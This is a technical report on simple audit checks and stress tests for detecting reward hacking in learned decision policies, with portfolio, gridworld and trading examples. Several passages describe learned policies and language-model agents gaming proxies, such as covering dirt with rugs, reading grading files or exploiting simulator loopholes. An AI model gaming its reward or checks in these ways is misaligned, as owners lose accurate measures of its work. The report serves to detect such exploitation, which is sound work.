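# Simple Auditable Checks and Stress Tests for Detecting Proxy Exploitation in Learned Decision Policies

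## Learned policies, proxy objectives and limits

A learned decision policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, and that is learned from data or simulation rather than written by a programmer. Such policies allocate money among assets, split large orders on stock exchanges, run the heating in office buildings and schedule jobs on shared machines. Training increases a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for the true objective, which is what the policy's owner wants. Sometimes a policy improves the proxy objective at the expense of the true one by exploiting a flaw in the proxy objective, the simulator or the rules. This report uses the term proxy exploitation for this behavior, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming, and the term loophole for the flaw.

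Regulators, clients and risk departments that suspect proxy exploitation can rarely inspect the policy's internals, but they can still run simple checks. They can count how often the policy broke a limit, compare its losses with a threshold, tighten a constraint and measure how the score changes, or test the policy under hard conditions alongside another policy that does not use the loophole. A check here is a diagnostic that applies a fixed rule to logs or test runs, with no learned component. The results are easy to compute but harder to interpret, because bad luck alone can cause a policy to fail a check and some kinds of exploitation do not affect the result.

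### How a policy learns

A hypothetical policy divides a portfolio among equities, bonds and cash. Every morning it receives a state, which includes recent prices, current holdings and perhaps a measure of market volatility. It returns an action, the new split. When trading closes, the environment (the market plus the accounting system) sends back a reward, a single number for how well the day went. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025), which applies the same vocabulary to heating and cooling in buildings, uses "episode" to mean a complete run from a starting state to a terminal one. For the portfolio, an episode could be a year of 250 trading days.

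Reinforcement learning methods find a policy by trial and error on such rewards, without being shown the right actions. The learner starts with a more or less arbitrary policy, runs it through many episodes, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its parameters so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard formulas. The return of one run is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the value J(π) of a policy π is the expected return over all the runs it might produce. The discount factor γ, at most 1, shrinks later rewards; at γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

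The learner receives only a numerical reward. Sutton and Barto advise in *Reinforcement Learning* that a goal should specify what the designers want, not how to achieve it. Because the learner is free to choose how, it can find strategies that nobody had thought of, but this freedom also means that training treats a reward from a simulator bug exactly like any other reward.

### Why the trained objective is a proxy

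Training requires a numerical score at every step, and what an owner wants rarely comes in that form. The portfolio's owner may want enough money to pay pensions in twenty years without a forced sale before then. No one can calculate that at the end of a trading day, but average daily return is available, so the imagined policy trains on that. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same reason for language models: true human preferences are expensive, noisy and hard to observe, so developers train on scores built from human ratings, other models' judgments or automatic checkers.

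The gap can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose one version of the portfolio policy earns an average of 0.04% a day. A second version sells insurance against market crashes and earns 0.05% on every ordinary day, but loses 40% of the portfolio once in 2,500 days. Averaged over those days, the crash costs 0.016% a day, so the second version's true average is about 0.034%. It scores higher than the first in a simulated year without a crash, and an optimiser run only on such years will select it.

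Skalse and colleagues give an even smaller example, a robot that cleans houses. The owner values three rooms equally, at one point each, but the proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true objective, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true objective. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is also incomplete, but in this setting it never reverses the true order. An incomplete proxy is therefore not always dangerous, but nobody can tell whether it is without some knowledge of the true objective.

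Designers often see part of the problem and add terms to the reward. The currency-trading system in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) computes separate components for profit, holding, volatility, drawdown, transaction costs and overtrading. It clips their sum to a fixed range and gives the learner only the clipped value. If the floor is −1, totals of −1 and −5 produce the same reward in training, so the objective is cruder than the designers' list of concerns. The system logs every component at every step, so an auditor can see the separate values that the learner did not receive.

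### Why limits stand beside the reward

A designer can discourage losses by adding a penalty to the reward. *PPO-HRAP* (2026) describes a trading policy whose reward is the logarithmic growth of the portfolio minus penalties for a new increase in drawdown, for distance from a target allocation and for turnover. Drawdown is the fall of a cumulative quantity from its highest value so far. For example, a portfolio that climbs from 100 to 120 and then drops to 108 has a drawdown of 10%. The drawdown penalty grows when the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, is unusually high.

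When a limit is enforced only by a penalty, training favours breaking it whenever the expected gain is larger than the penalty. For example, if the daily penalty for holding more than 50% in equities is 0.05% of the portfolio's value and the extra equities are expected to bring in 0.08%, training favours going over. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and with too severe a penalty the agent may learn nothing at all. They recommend putting what the agent should do in the reward and what it should not do in separate constraints. A hard limit belongs in the constraints because no amount of reward is meant to justify breaking it.

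Some systems enforce the limit automatically. *TT-DAC-PS* (2026) trains a policy to carry out large trades in small pieces and applies a cap when converting the policy's output into a number of shares, so the system cannot send an oversized order. More often, the limit is a written rule, and somebody has to check whether the policy stayed within it.

People also write the limits, and a badly written limit can fail just as a badly written reward can. Ray and colleagues consider the objection that constraints therefore only move the specification problem. They reply that a limit such as "do not physically strike a human" carries over from task to task, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for the next, and that learning methods can also infer limits from human data. They acknowledge that part of this is conjecture, and the objection still applies to auditors' work. If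 an equity cap counts shares but ignores options on shares, a policy can take on nearly the same risk without a single breach. A breach is one decision or period in which the policy exceeds a limit.

The imagined portfolio policy has the following features, and they stay the same in every worked example.

| Feature | Value | Over a 250-day audit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | average daily return | 250 daily figures |
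| Volatility | 10% a year | daily standard deviation of about 0.63% |
| Equity cap | 50% of the portfolio, every day | no breach permitted |
| Daily loss limit | a loss that the policy may exceed on 1% of days | 2.5 days on average |
| Drawdown threshold | 10% below the highest value so far | one running comparison |

Daily volatility is 10% divided by the square root of 250, assuming that one day's return is unrelated to the next. If returns also followed a normal distribution with a mean near zero, the daily loss limit would be about 2.33 standard deviations, or roughly 1.47%.

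### The constrained decision problem

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the problem in its usual form, the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Beside the reward r there is a cost c, which the environment also issues at each step, and C(π) is the expected sum of costs in the same way that J(π) is the expected sum of rewards. The task is then:

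maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b

There can be several costs, each with its own bound. For the imagined policy, let c be 1 on a day with a breach and 0 on any other day. Without discounting, C(π) is then the expected number of breaches in a year. The daily loss limit corresponds to b = 2.5 and the equity cap to b = 0.

C(π) is an average, so a policy can satisfy a constraint on it and still breach the underlying limit. If the equity cap were a bound on the average equity share, a policy with 40% in equities on 240 days and 90% on the other 10 would average 42% and satisfy the 50% cap, despite exceeding 50% on ten days. Averaging across possible years is harder to notice. A policy that never exceeds its loss limit in 95 years out of 100, and exceeds it on 50 days in each of the other five, has an expected count of exactly 2.5 days a year and satisfies the constraint, but an auditor who sees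 only one year will most likely find no breaches.

Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, make this criticism of the standard formulation in general. A bound that applies only from the starting state lets low early costs offset high later ones, and lets high-cost runs average out against low-cost ones. One example is an online service with an error budget, an allowance for failures over some period. The expected number of failures can be within budget at the start even though the service steers into a congested state from which expected failures far exceed the budget. They propose bounding the expected remaining cost after every history the policy can reach. This fixes much of the problem, but it still bounds an expectation, so a single breach remains possible when the bound is positive.

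To exclude single breaches, the constraint has to apply to every step. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, defines such a constraint, which limits the cost of each transition. The ordinary version excludes single breaches only if costs cannot be negative and b is zero, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only when all of them are (leaving aside events of zero probability). For b between 0 and 1, the chance of at least one breach in a year can be as high as b, so b = 0.1 allows a breach in one year out of ten. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that designers usually set the bound above zero in practice.

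Training a policy under a cost constraint does not guarantee that even its average cost stays within the limit b. Achiam and colleagues prove that after one update of their algorithm the expected cost exceeds b by at most √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1−γ)², where δ limits the size of the update and ε is the largest change in expected cost in any state from following the new policy for one step. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that bound is about 1,400 times ε, which is far too loose to be reassuring. When Ray and colleagues tested the algorithm on a suite of simulated robots, it did worse than methods that adjust a penalty during training. The logs still need checking even when a policy was trained with the limit.

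### What an auditor has and lacks

An auditor usually has logs of actions and outcomes and the rulebook that sets the limits. Sometimes there is also a simulator and a frozen copy of the policy, whose parameters no longer change. The auditor usually lacks the training history and the true objective, which the owner has never written down in a measurable form. The rulebook may also be sparse. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) examined 75 large American money managers that disclose AI use in regulatory filings and found that only 24 report a formal governance policy for it.

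*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts investigators by what they can obtain. White-box access includes the model's weights and training data. A company that deploys someone else's model typically has grey-box access, which covers logs and action traces but not weights or training data. An outside regulator typically has black-box access, which covers inputs, outputs and externally visible behaviour. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and lets one standard procedure fit many systems, while *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that rigorous audits need more. For the simplest checks, the completeness of the logs matters more than the category of access. An investigator can count breaches without the weights, but must be able to rerun the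 policy to tighten a constraint and measure the response.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) describes how an auditor can run a frozen policy and record the state, action, reward and next state at every step. Re-executing the record shows that it matches what ran, but not how the policy was produced or whether whoever kept the record was honest. A good score also does not determine how a policy behaves. In Liu's experiments on two small benchmark tasks, independently trained policies chose the same action in 51.4% of fresh states, no better than chance, although simple rules extracted from their logs overlapped substantially.

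Simulation can settle questions that logs leave open. *When Is Inaction a Mistake?* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) audited frozen trading policies that often chose not to trade. Such a policy may be responding sensibly to trading costs, may lack useful information, or may just be bad, and its return and turnover are not enough to tell which. In a simulated market with noisy signals, 49 of 50 policies counted as wrongly inactive when compared with a near-optimal reference that remembered past signals. The number fell to 38 when the reference was given only what each policy could observe at the time, so the verdict on the other 11 had depended on information those policies did not have. An auditor with only logs could not have made this correction, and no such reference exists for real markets.

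It also matters whether the policy stays the same during the audit. In use, the system in *PPO-HRAP* logs the reward for evaluation and makes no further updates to its policy. The imagined policy is also frozen for the whole year. Many trading systems, however, retrain as new data arrive, and Aldridge and Krawciw argue that governance built around one-off validation fails for this reason. Over 250 trading days, monthly retraining produces about twelve policies, with about 21 days of evidence for each.

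### Beyond finance

Many of the examples come from finance because firms there log limits and losses every day and already hold regular reviews. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (2025) schedules weekly or monthly queries on which constraint was tightest, how often any permissible action existed, and how the worst losses compared with plan. The checks also work for any other system with a log and a limit. For example, a heating controller rewarded for saving energy can have a minimum room temperature, and a job scheduler rewarded for throughput can have a maximum waiting time.

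Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, also produce logs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training such models, advises recording every run in full, because the score goes up when a model games it and so cannot serve as the warning. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports running fixed-rule checks of this kind every one to three days during training, on 10,000 to 100,000 sessions at a time across 147 environments. The checks searched for sessions with more than one final result, attempts to read the grading program's files, and large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant that a constant answer was earning points. The developers checked each hit against the raw event logs before acting on it.

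## What counts as proxy exploitation

Skalse and colleagues formally define reward hacking as a property of a pair of reward functions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formally defines it as a result of training a policy on one of the two functions. An auditor needs parts of both definitions, plus evidence that neither one requires.

### Hackable proxies

A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

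J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

In other words, some change of policy raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return. Whether such a change exists depends on which policies are available. The house-cleaning robot's attic-and-bedroom proxy was unhackable only because the robot either cleaned a room or left it alone. Suppose it can also choose at random whether to clean a room. Policy A cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, so it scores 0.6 on both measures. Policy B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, so it scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true objective. Switching from B to A raises the expected proxy return by 0.1 and lowers the expected true return by 0.9.

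Skalse and colleagues prove that, if randomised policies are available, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Each policy can be treated as a point with these frequencies as coordinates, and a reward function ranks the points by how far they lie along a fixed direction. If two reward functions have different directions, a small step from almost any point can raise the value under one and lower it under the other. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because these sets also contain small steps in every direction. Finite sets of policies are an exception, because a useful unhackable proxy always exists for them.

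We therefore learn very little about a particular policy from knowing that it was trained on a hackable proxy. The definition is also symmetric, so an obscure policy with a terrible proxy score and an excellent true score is enough to make the pair hackable, even though training on the proxy would probably never find it. Skalse and colleagues warn that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked, and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) add in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that we cannot tell from hackability whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful.

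### Comparing a policy with a reference

Laidlaw and colleagues start from how designers choose proxies. A designer usually has some ordinary behaviour in mind and picks a measure that tracks the goal under that behaviour. The definition calls this behaviour the base policy, here the reference policy π_ref. Over the states and actions that π_ref visits, the proxy and true rewards must have a correlation r greater than zero. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy π optimised for the proxy has

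J_true(π) < J_true(π_ref)

The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. Maximising that reward would produce terrible results, but nobody would call it hacking.

One of the paper's examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed, which is correlated with the true reward under a standard model of human driving. After training on speed alone, the autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so the highway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. The median true reward was about −57,400, compared with −2,280 for the reference policy. The median true reward also fell below the reference policy's in the other four environments, which included insulin dosing and pandemic restrictions.

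Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) show in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the true reward can be arbitrarily bad in states the reference policy never visits, without violating the correlation condition. If the reference for the imagined portfolio policy is a fixed mix of equities, bonds and cash, higher daily returns may well accompany better-funded pensions. But that correlation doesn't show whether the same would hold for returns from selling crash insurance, which the fixed mix never does.

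The definition has two weaknesses for audits. The first is that it leaves the choice of reference open. Marklund and colleagues object that a policy can do worse than a very good reference and still be useful, and that a single reference gives no scale for the size of the loss. They use the value obtained with no agent deployed as the threshold for harm. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a stricter comparison, in which a proxy is misspecified if its best policy earns less true reward than the best possible policy. Almost any practical proxy would fail that test, including many useful ones.

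Second, the definition does not require the proxy score to have risen. If training went badly and the policy scores below the reference on both measures, the inequality still holds. Laidlaw and colleagues can assume that optimisation worked because they ran it, but an auditor has to check whether the proxy score rose.

### Three things to show

The first two parts of a standard of proof come from applying the inequalities of Skalse and colleagues to only two policies, the trained one and a reference that the auditor fixed beforehand. The third part comes from the meaning of "exploit".

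1. Proxy gain: the policy's expected proxy return is higher than the reference's.
2. True loss: its expected true return is lower than the same reference's.
3. Dependence: the proxy gain shrinks or disappears when the policy cannot use the suspected flaw.

The third part is needed because a proxy can have a flaw that isn't the source of a policy's gain. Suppose the portfolio policy cuts trading costs by 0.3% a year, a real improvement, but also moves the bonds into a fund with an extra fee of 0.5% a year that the reported return leaves out. Relative to the reference, the proxy is up 0.3% and the true result is down 0.2%. If the owner bans the fund, the proxy gain is still 0.3%, so it did not come from the missing fee. Adding the fee to the score would erase the gain, but this is a weaker test because a fully corrected score ranks every policy with a true loss below the reference, wherever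 its proxy gain came from.

*StoreBench* (2026), a simulated online shop for testing software agents, offers an example of a dependence test. Every exploit found in 756 trials and a search of the code was closed, and then all of them were replayed as a single policy. That policy averaged 0.04, compared with 0.46 to 0.76 for honest trading policies, as expected if its earlier payoffs had come from the loopholes.

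*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), an experiment on language models trained against an automated judge, uses a working definition close to the three-part standard. An output counts as exploitation if the judge accepts it, the known answer shows it is wrong, and it belongs to a named family of loopholes. To exclude the judge's initial errors, the share of such outputs must also rise at least five percentage points above that of the starting policy, which serves as the reference, at two consecutive evaluations. The third condition is looser than a dependence test because it classifies outputs without removing the loophole.

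The flaw can lie in the score or in the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a survey of cases, separates the two but calls the boundary fuzzy because the score and the environment's rules together define the task. For example, a return figure that omits a fee is a flaw in the score, while a simulator that fills orders at out-of-date prices is a flaw in the environment.

The simple checks cover the three parts unevenly, and none of them measures the true objective directly.

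| Family of checks | Proxy gain | True loss | Dependence on the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting breaches | Not addressed | Indirectly, if the limit protects something the owner wants | Not addressed |
| Drawdown against a threshold | Not addressed | Indirectly, from one realised history | Not addressed |
| Constraint tightening | Yes, if the reference goes through the same test | Not addressed | Yes, if the new constraint blocks the suspected flaw |
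| Stress tests with matched controls | Yes, if the runs record the score | Indirectly, if the simulator can measure the harm | Yes, if the altered condition affects the suspected flaw |

### The cleaning gridworld

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses an environment small enough to measure everything. A cleaning robot has 40 steps on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one of them a bin. It can move, vacuum up dirt, empty its load into the bin, or lay a rug over dirt, and it can carry only one unit of dirt at a time. A cheap sensor counts the cells that look clean, including those under rugs. The dirty cells and the bin do not count, so the reading starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward is the number of units delivered to the bin, at most four.

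The robot can raise the sensor reading without cleaning by covering dirt with a rug, or by picking up a unit of dirt and never delivering it, since the cell looks clean as soon as the dirt is gone. Before training anything, Osei ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One that covered dirt reached a reading of 24.0 with no deliveries, and one that picked up and delivered dirt reached 23.9 with 3.6 deliveries on average.

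These figures show an obvious true loss but almost no proxy gain, because the final sensor reading doesn't reflect how quickly the gains came. Covering dirt is faster than picking it up because the robot skips the trips to the bin. Osei's training used a discount factor of 0.95, so earlier gains counted for more. A policy that covers dirt at steps 4, 8, 12 and 16 has a discounted sum of sensor gains of about 2.46, compared with about 1.77 for a policy that picks up dirt at steps 4, 14, 24 and 34. An auditor should therefore measure the proxy gain on the objective used in training.

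Whether a policy counts as proxy exploitation also depends on the reference policy. Compared with a robot that does nothing, the covering policy has a proxy gain but no true loss, because neither delivers anything.

Osei then trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action, for 500 episodes on the sensor signal. A small bonus for moving towards dirt or the bin guided exploration without changing which policy is optimal. The final policy reached a reading of 23, three points above the starting value, with two rugs and no deliveries. The rugs account for only two of those points, so the third would have to be a unit still on board at the end. However, Osei reports a total gain of 2 for this run, so the published figures are inconsistent by one point.

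The fix adds a penalty of 1 for every rug and 1 for ending an episode with an undelivered load. Training subtracts twice the total penalty from the reward. The new policy also reached 23, but with two deliveries and no rugs.

The penalty may not account for all of the improvement, because Osei also trained this second agent for 800 episodes instead of 500 and drew half of each training batch from honest demonstrations. In an earlier version, the demonstrations were lost partway through training, and true performance fell back towards that of the first agent. A run with demonstrations and no penalty would have separated the two effects. Osei trained on only one layout and reports a single final run for each agent.

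### An identity between proxy, truth and cost

Each unit of dirt can end an episode in only four ways.

| Outcome for one unit of dirt | Sensor gain | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| In the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Picked up but undelivered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Still on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row the sensor gain equals the true reward plus the cost, so the same holds for the whole episode:

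proxy gain = true reward + cost

For the second agent, this gives 3 = 2 + 1. Since the policy laid no rugs, the cost of 1 must be an undelivered unit. Osei nevertheless describes the policy as free of abandonment and attributes its shortfall to inefficient movement near the edges of the grid. The robot may have run out of time. The cost signal is the same whether a policy would never deliver its last load or was on its way to the bin when the episode ended.

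The identity also implies that if a rule keeps the cost at or below K, the true reward in every episode is at least the proxy gain minus K. If the proxy gain is 3 and K is 1, the robot must have delivered at least two units. Osei proved this bound but did not train a policy under such a rule.

Substituting the identity into the penalised score, and ignoring the discount and the exploration bonus, gives

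proxy gain − 2 × cost = true reward − cost

The penalised agent was therefore training on the true reward with an extra penalty for cheating. As Osei stresses, the agent never receives the true reward as a signal. But anyone who can compute the cost can recover the true reward by subtraction, so the designer could already fully measure the true objective and hardly needed a proxy.

This measurement is usually missing outside a toy world. The gridworld identity holds only if the proxy and the true objective use the same unit, every unit of dirt has exactly one outcome, and the cost covers every exploit. A real robot could push dirt under a sofa, which would raise the sensor reading by 1 and leave both the true reward and the cost at 0. Osei warns that the identity depends on the clean partition of outcomes, and leaves open the question of when similar identities exist.

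For the portfolio, the gap between daily return and secure pensions includes the expected loss from crashes that have not happened, which does not appear in any log. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that the true objective has more dimensions than any practical evaluation, and that optimised policies shift effort towards the dimensions being evaluated. If this is right, some of the harm from optimising a proxy will always go unmeasured.

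### Other causes of the same evidence

Without an identity, the auditor has to infer a true loss from breaches, drawdowns and poor results, all of which can have innocent causes.

An incompetent policy does badly on the true objective without gaining on the proxy. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) trained policies in a simulated broker's market where a formula gives the best action, and verified that the reward matched the broker's real payoff. With random client orders, the policies still traded badly after four million steps. Separate training on correct examples showed that the networks could represent the right actions, but the part of the system that estimates the value of actions could not reliably rank similar ones. An auditor who saw only the poor trading might have blamed the reward. Comparing proxy scores prevents that mistake, because the policies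 also scored below the known solution on the reward they were trained on.

The standard of proof concerns expected returns, but luck affects any single year's result, so one year cannot establish or rule out a true loss. A true loss is harder to detect after a good year. If a crash occurs about once in 2,500 days, the policy that sells crash insurance has about a 90% chance of getting through a 250-day audit without one. In that case, only inspecting its holdings or simulating a crash will expose it.

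Overfitting to a test period produces a proxy gain that disappears on new data, whereas an exploiting policy keeps its gain as long as the loophole remains. If a firm tries 50 unrelated strategies with no skill and 10% annual volatility, the best of them will beat the average by about 22 percentage points in the test year but will have no advantage, on average, the next year. Wong and Campajola guard against overfitting by selecting among saved versions of a policy on one set of simulated price paths and testing the winner on another.

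The distinction is harder to draw when the proxy is a statistical estimate, such as a reward model fitted to human ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares this to adaptive data analysis, in which the analyst reuses data that shaped earlier choices. The optimised policy moves towards outputs that were rare in the ratings, where the reward model's errors are largest. The root cause is estimation error, but this is still exploitation by the three-part standard, because the score stays high on new prompts while people judge the answers poorly.

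Changed conditions can also hurt a policy that was sound when it was built. When Wong and Campajola changed the cost of execution, their frozen analytical policy was no longer the best one, although it had exploited nothing. Other failures are harder to tell from exploitation. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) trained portfolio policies to follow written allocation rules. The policies broke the rules on 5.7–8.8% of days in rising markets and on 15–25% of days in crises, when they exceeded the equity cap. Holding too much equity in a crisis looks like taking extra risk for return, but the study attributes the breaches to slow adjustment, since the same policies were also slow to buy equities back after the stress had passed. Testing the reference under the same changed conditions helps here, because it shows whether the policy lost more than the reference did.

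A policy that takes a risk its owner accepts can make exactly the same trades as one that exploits a proxy. Suppose the crash insurance paid better, so that the policy earned 0.06% on ordinary days. After the occasional 40% loss, it would average about 0.044% a day, more than the honest policy's 0.04%. One owner might accept a crash every ten years for that return, while another, with pensions to pay, would not. For the first owner there is no true loss. An auditor can distinguish the two cases only if the owner recorded the acceptable risk before the results came in. Low risk alone does not rule out exploitation. In *Empirical Limits of Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning versus Gas-Aware Routing* (2026), the policies with the strongest risk penalties made the most use of a simulator bug.

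## Counting breaches of hard limits

To count breaches, an auditor compares each logged decision or outcome with the limit and adds up the cases that exceed it. Dividing the total by the exposure, which is the number of decisions or periods in which a breach could have occurred, gives the breach rate:

breach rate = breach count ÷ exposure

If the imagined portfolio policy holds more than 50% in equities on 5 of 250 days, the breach count is 5 and the breach rate is 2%. Anyone with the holdings and the rulebook can recompute both numbers. The numbers can prove that the policy broke a rule, but not that it gained anything by doing so.

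### What to count

The same conduct can produce very different breach rates, depending on the unit counted. Suppose the policy rebalances every five minutes, 78 times in a trading day, and exceeds the cap at a single rebalancing on each of 5 days. The rate is still 2% per day, but it is 5 in 19,500, or about 0.03%, per decision. Both figures are correct, and a firm that chooses between them afterwards will prefer the lower one, so the auditor should fix the unit before seeing the log. When there are several limits, the auditor must also decide whether a day on which the policy breaks three of them counts once or three times.

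The definition of a breach also affects how effective a safeguard appears. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) describes tests of a shield, a separate layer that corrects forbidden actions before the system executes them, on robots working near moving hazards. The shield cut the share of runs with a collision from 65.62% to 27.27%, a 58% reduction. Under a narrower definition, which required a recorded contact between robot and hazard, the share fell from 53.85% to 13.17%, a 76% reduction. The four systems in the comparison ranked in the same order under both definitions.

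### Limits on actions and limits on outcomes

An equity cap limits an action. The policy chooses the split every morning, so if it puts 55% into equities when the cap is 50%, the policy alone caused the breach. Market movements can also cause a breach if holdings are measured later in the day. If the policy puts 49% into equities, and equities then rise 5% while everything else stays flat, the equity share at the close is 50.2%. This breaches a 50% cap on closing holdings but not a 50% cap on orders.

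A daily loss limit applies to an outcome, which depends partly on luck. The imagined policy is expected to exceed its limit of about 1.47% on 2.5 days a year. If the market becomes 50% more volatile and the policy keeps the same holdings, its annual volatility rises from 10% to 15%. A loss of 1.47% is then only about 1.55 standard deviations, and the expected number of breaches rises to about 15 a year. A policy that raised its own risk by 50% in a calm market would produce the same number. Running the reference policy through the same days helps to distinguish the two cases.

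A single breach of the equity cap therefore proves a violation, but breaches of the loss limit have to be compared with the number expected by chance.

### Hard limits and penalties

A breach count also has to be interpreted differently if training penalised breaches but did not rule them out. As explained earlier, such training favours breaking a limit whenever the gain is larger than the penalty. Google Cloud's user guide *Reward hacking prevention* warns of the same problem in AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by repeatedly rewriting and scoring them. It recommends making the penalty much heavier and, if that fails, adding an instruction that solutions violating the constraint are invalid whatever their score.

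A heavier penalty discourages breaches but doesn't forbid them. If the owner set the penalty deliberately, ten logged breaches may be tradeoffs the owner would have approved. If the limit is hard, all ten are violations, and good results don't offset them. An auditor can't tell from the log which case applies, so the rulebook has to specify whether the limit is hard.

### A six-rule investment mandate

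*Internalizing Investment Mandates* counted breaches on a larger scale. Its policies divided a portfolio each day among ten exchange-traded funds: five in equities, three in bonds and two in commodities. They could not hold cash, borrow or sell short. The rules, which the researchers modelled on those of regulated funds, changed with the state of the market.

| Rule | Bull | Bear | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
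| Highest concentration score | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Lowest equity share | 40% | 15% | 0% |
| Highest equity share | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Lowest bond share | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Highest bond share | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Lowest commodity share | 0% | 5% | 15% |

The concentration score is the sum of the squared portfolio shares, so it is 1 for a single fund and 0.1 for ten equal holdings. A statistical model labelled each day Bull, Bear or Crisis based on eight measures of market stress, using only information available that day. No fixed portfolio can satisfy all the rules, because they require at least 40% in equities on Bull days and at most 30% on Crisis days.

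The researchers trained the policies on data from 2005 to 2020 and tested them on data from January 2021 to May 2026. They trained each kind of policy five times from different random starting points (seeds). Two kinds learned from return alone, and one of these also received the market label. The reward for a third kind included a penalty for every violation. The proposed method added a separate term to the training objective, an estimate of the probability that the policy's own allocation satisfied all six rules. No shield corrected allocations during the test, and a day counted as one breach if the portfolio broke any rule.

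| Portfolio or policy | Breach rate, all days | Breach rate, Crisis days | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| One US equity fund, held throughout | 100% | 100% | 100.5% |
| 60% equities, 40% bonds | 100% | 100% | 40.9% |
| Ten funds in equal shares | 7.2% | 100% | 69.5% |
| Simple rule-following allocator | 0% | 0% | 58.1% |
| Learner without limits | 96.2% ± 5.0 | 100% | 115.7% ± 53.8 |
| Learner without limits, with market label | 97.9% ± 3.0 | 98.1% ± 3.6 | 92.2% ± 56.3 |
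| Reward penalty | 33.4% ± 7.1 | 56.5% ± 14.8 | 58.7% ± 8.7 |
| Proposed method, weight 0.10 | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 14.9% ± 14.7 | 42.1% ± 4.7 |
| Proposed method, weight 0.15 | 4.8% ± 2.0 | 25.2% ± 22.2 | 39.8% ± 5.7 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across the five seeds. Raising the weight of the added term from 0.10 to 0.15 lowered the overall breach rate but raised the rate on Crisis days. Results vary too much across seeds to establish that the increase on Crisis days is real, but the example shows why the number of such days matters. The test window contained only 97 Crisis days, about one in fourteen, so a policy can do badly on all of them and still have a low overall rate, as the portfolio of ten equal shares did.

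The rates also apply only to policies that always take their average action, as these did in the test. During training, the policies varied their allocations randomly to explore, and the researchers acknowledge that keeping this variation in the test would have increased the violations. An auditor should therefore check that the frozen copy under test chooses its actions the same way as the copy that trades.

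### Breaches without exploitation

The reference portfolios in the table show that a high breach rate is weak evidence of exploitation. The single equity fund breached the limits every day because it was always 100% in equities. The 60/40 portfolio also had a 100% breach rate, although its equity and bond shares were within the limits for a Bull market. If it held one fund of each kind, its concentration score was 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, above the cap in every market state. The concentration rule counts a broad equity fund as one asset, even though the fund may hold hundreds of companies.

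Neither portfolio optimises anything, so neither can exploit a proxy. Yet their breach rates are as high as those of the two learners without limits, whose objective never included the rules. Any case that these learners exploited a proxy would have to start with their returns. They earned 116% and 92% on average, compared with 69.5% for the equal-share portfolio and 100.5% for the single equity fund, but the standard deviation across seeds was more than 50 percentage points. Ordinary equity exposure could explain most of the gain.

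Policies with similar breach rates can also behave differently. The learner with the market label and the single equity fund have almost the same breach rate on Crisis days. But the learner raised its average equity share from 55% in Bull markets to 68% in Crisis, the opposite of what the rules required, while the fund never changed its holdings.

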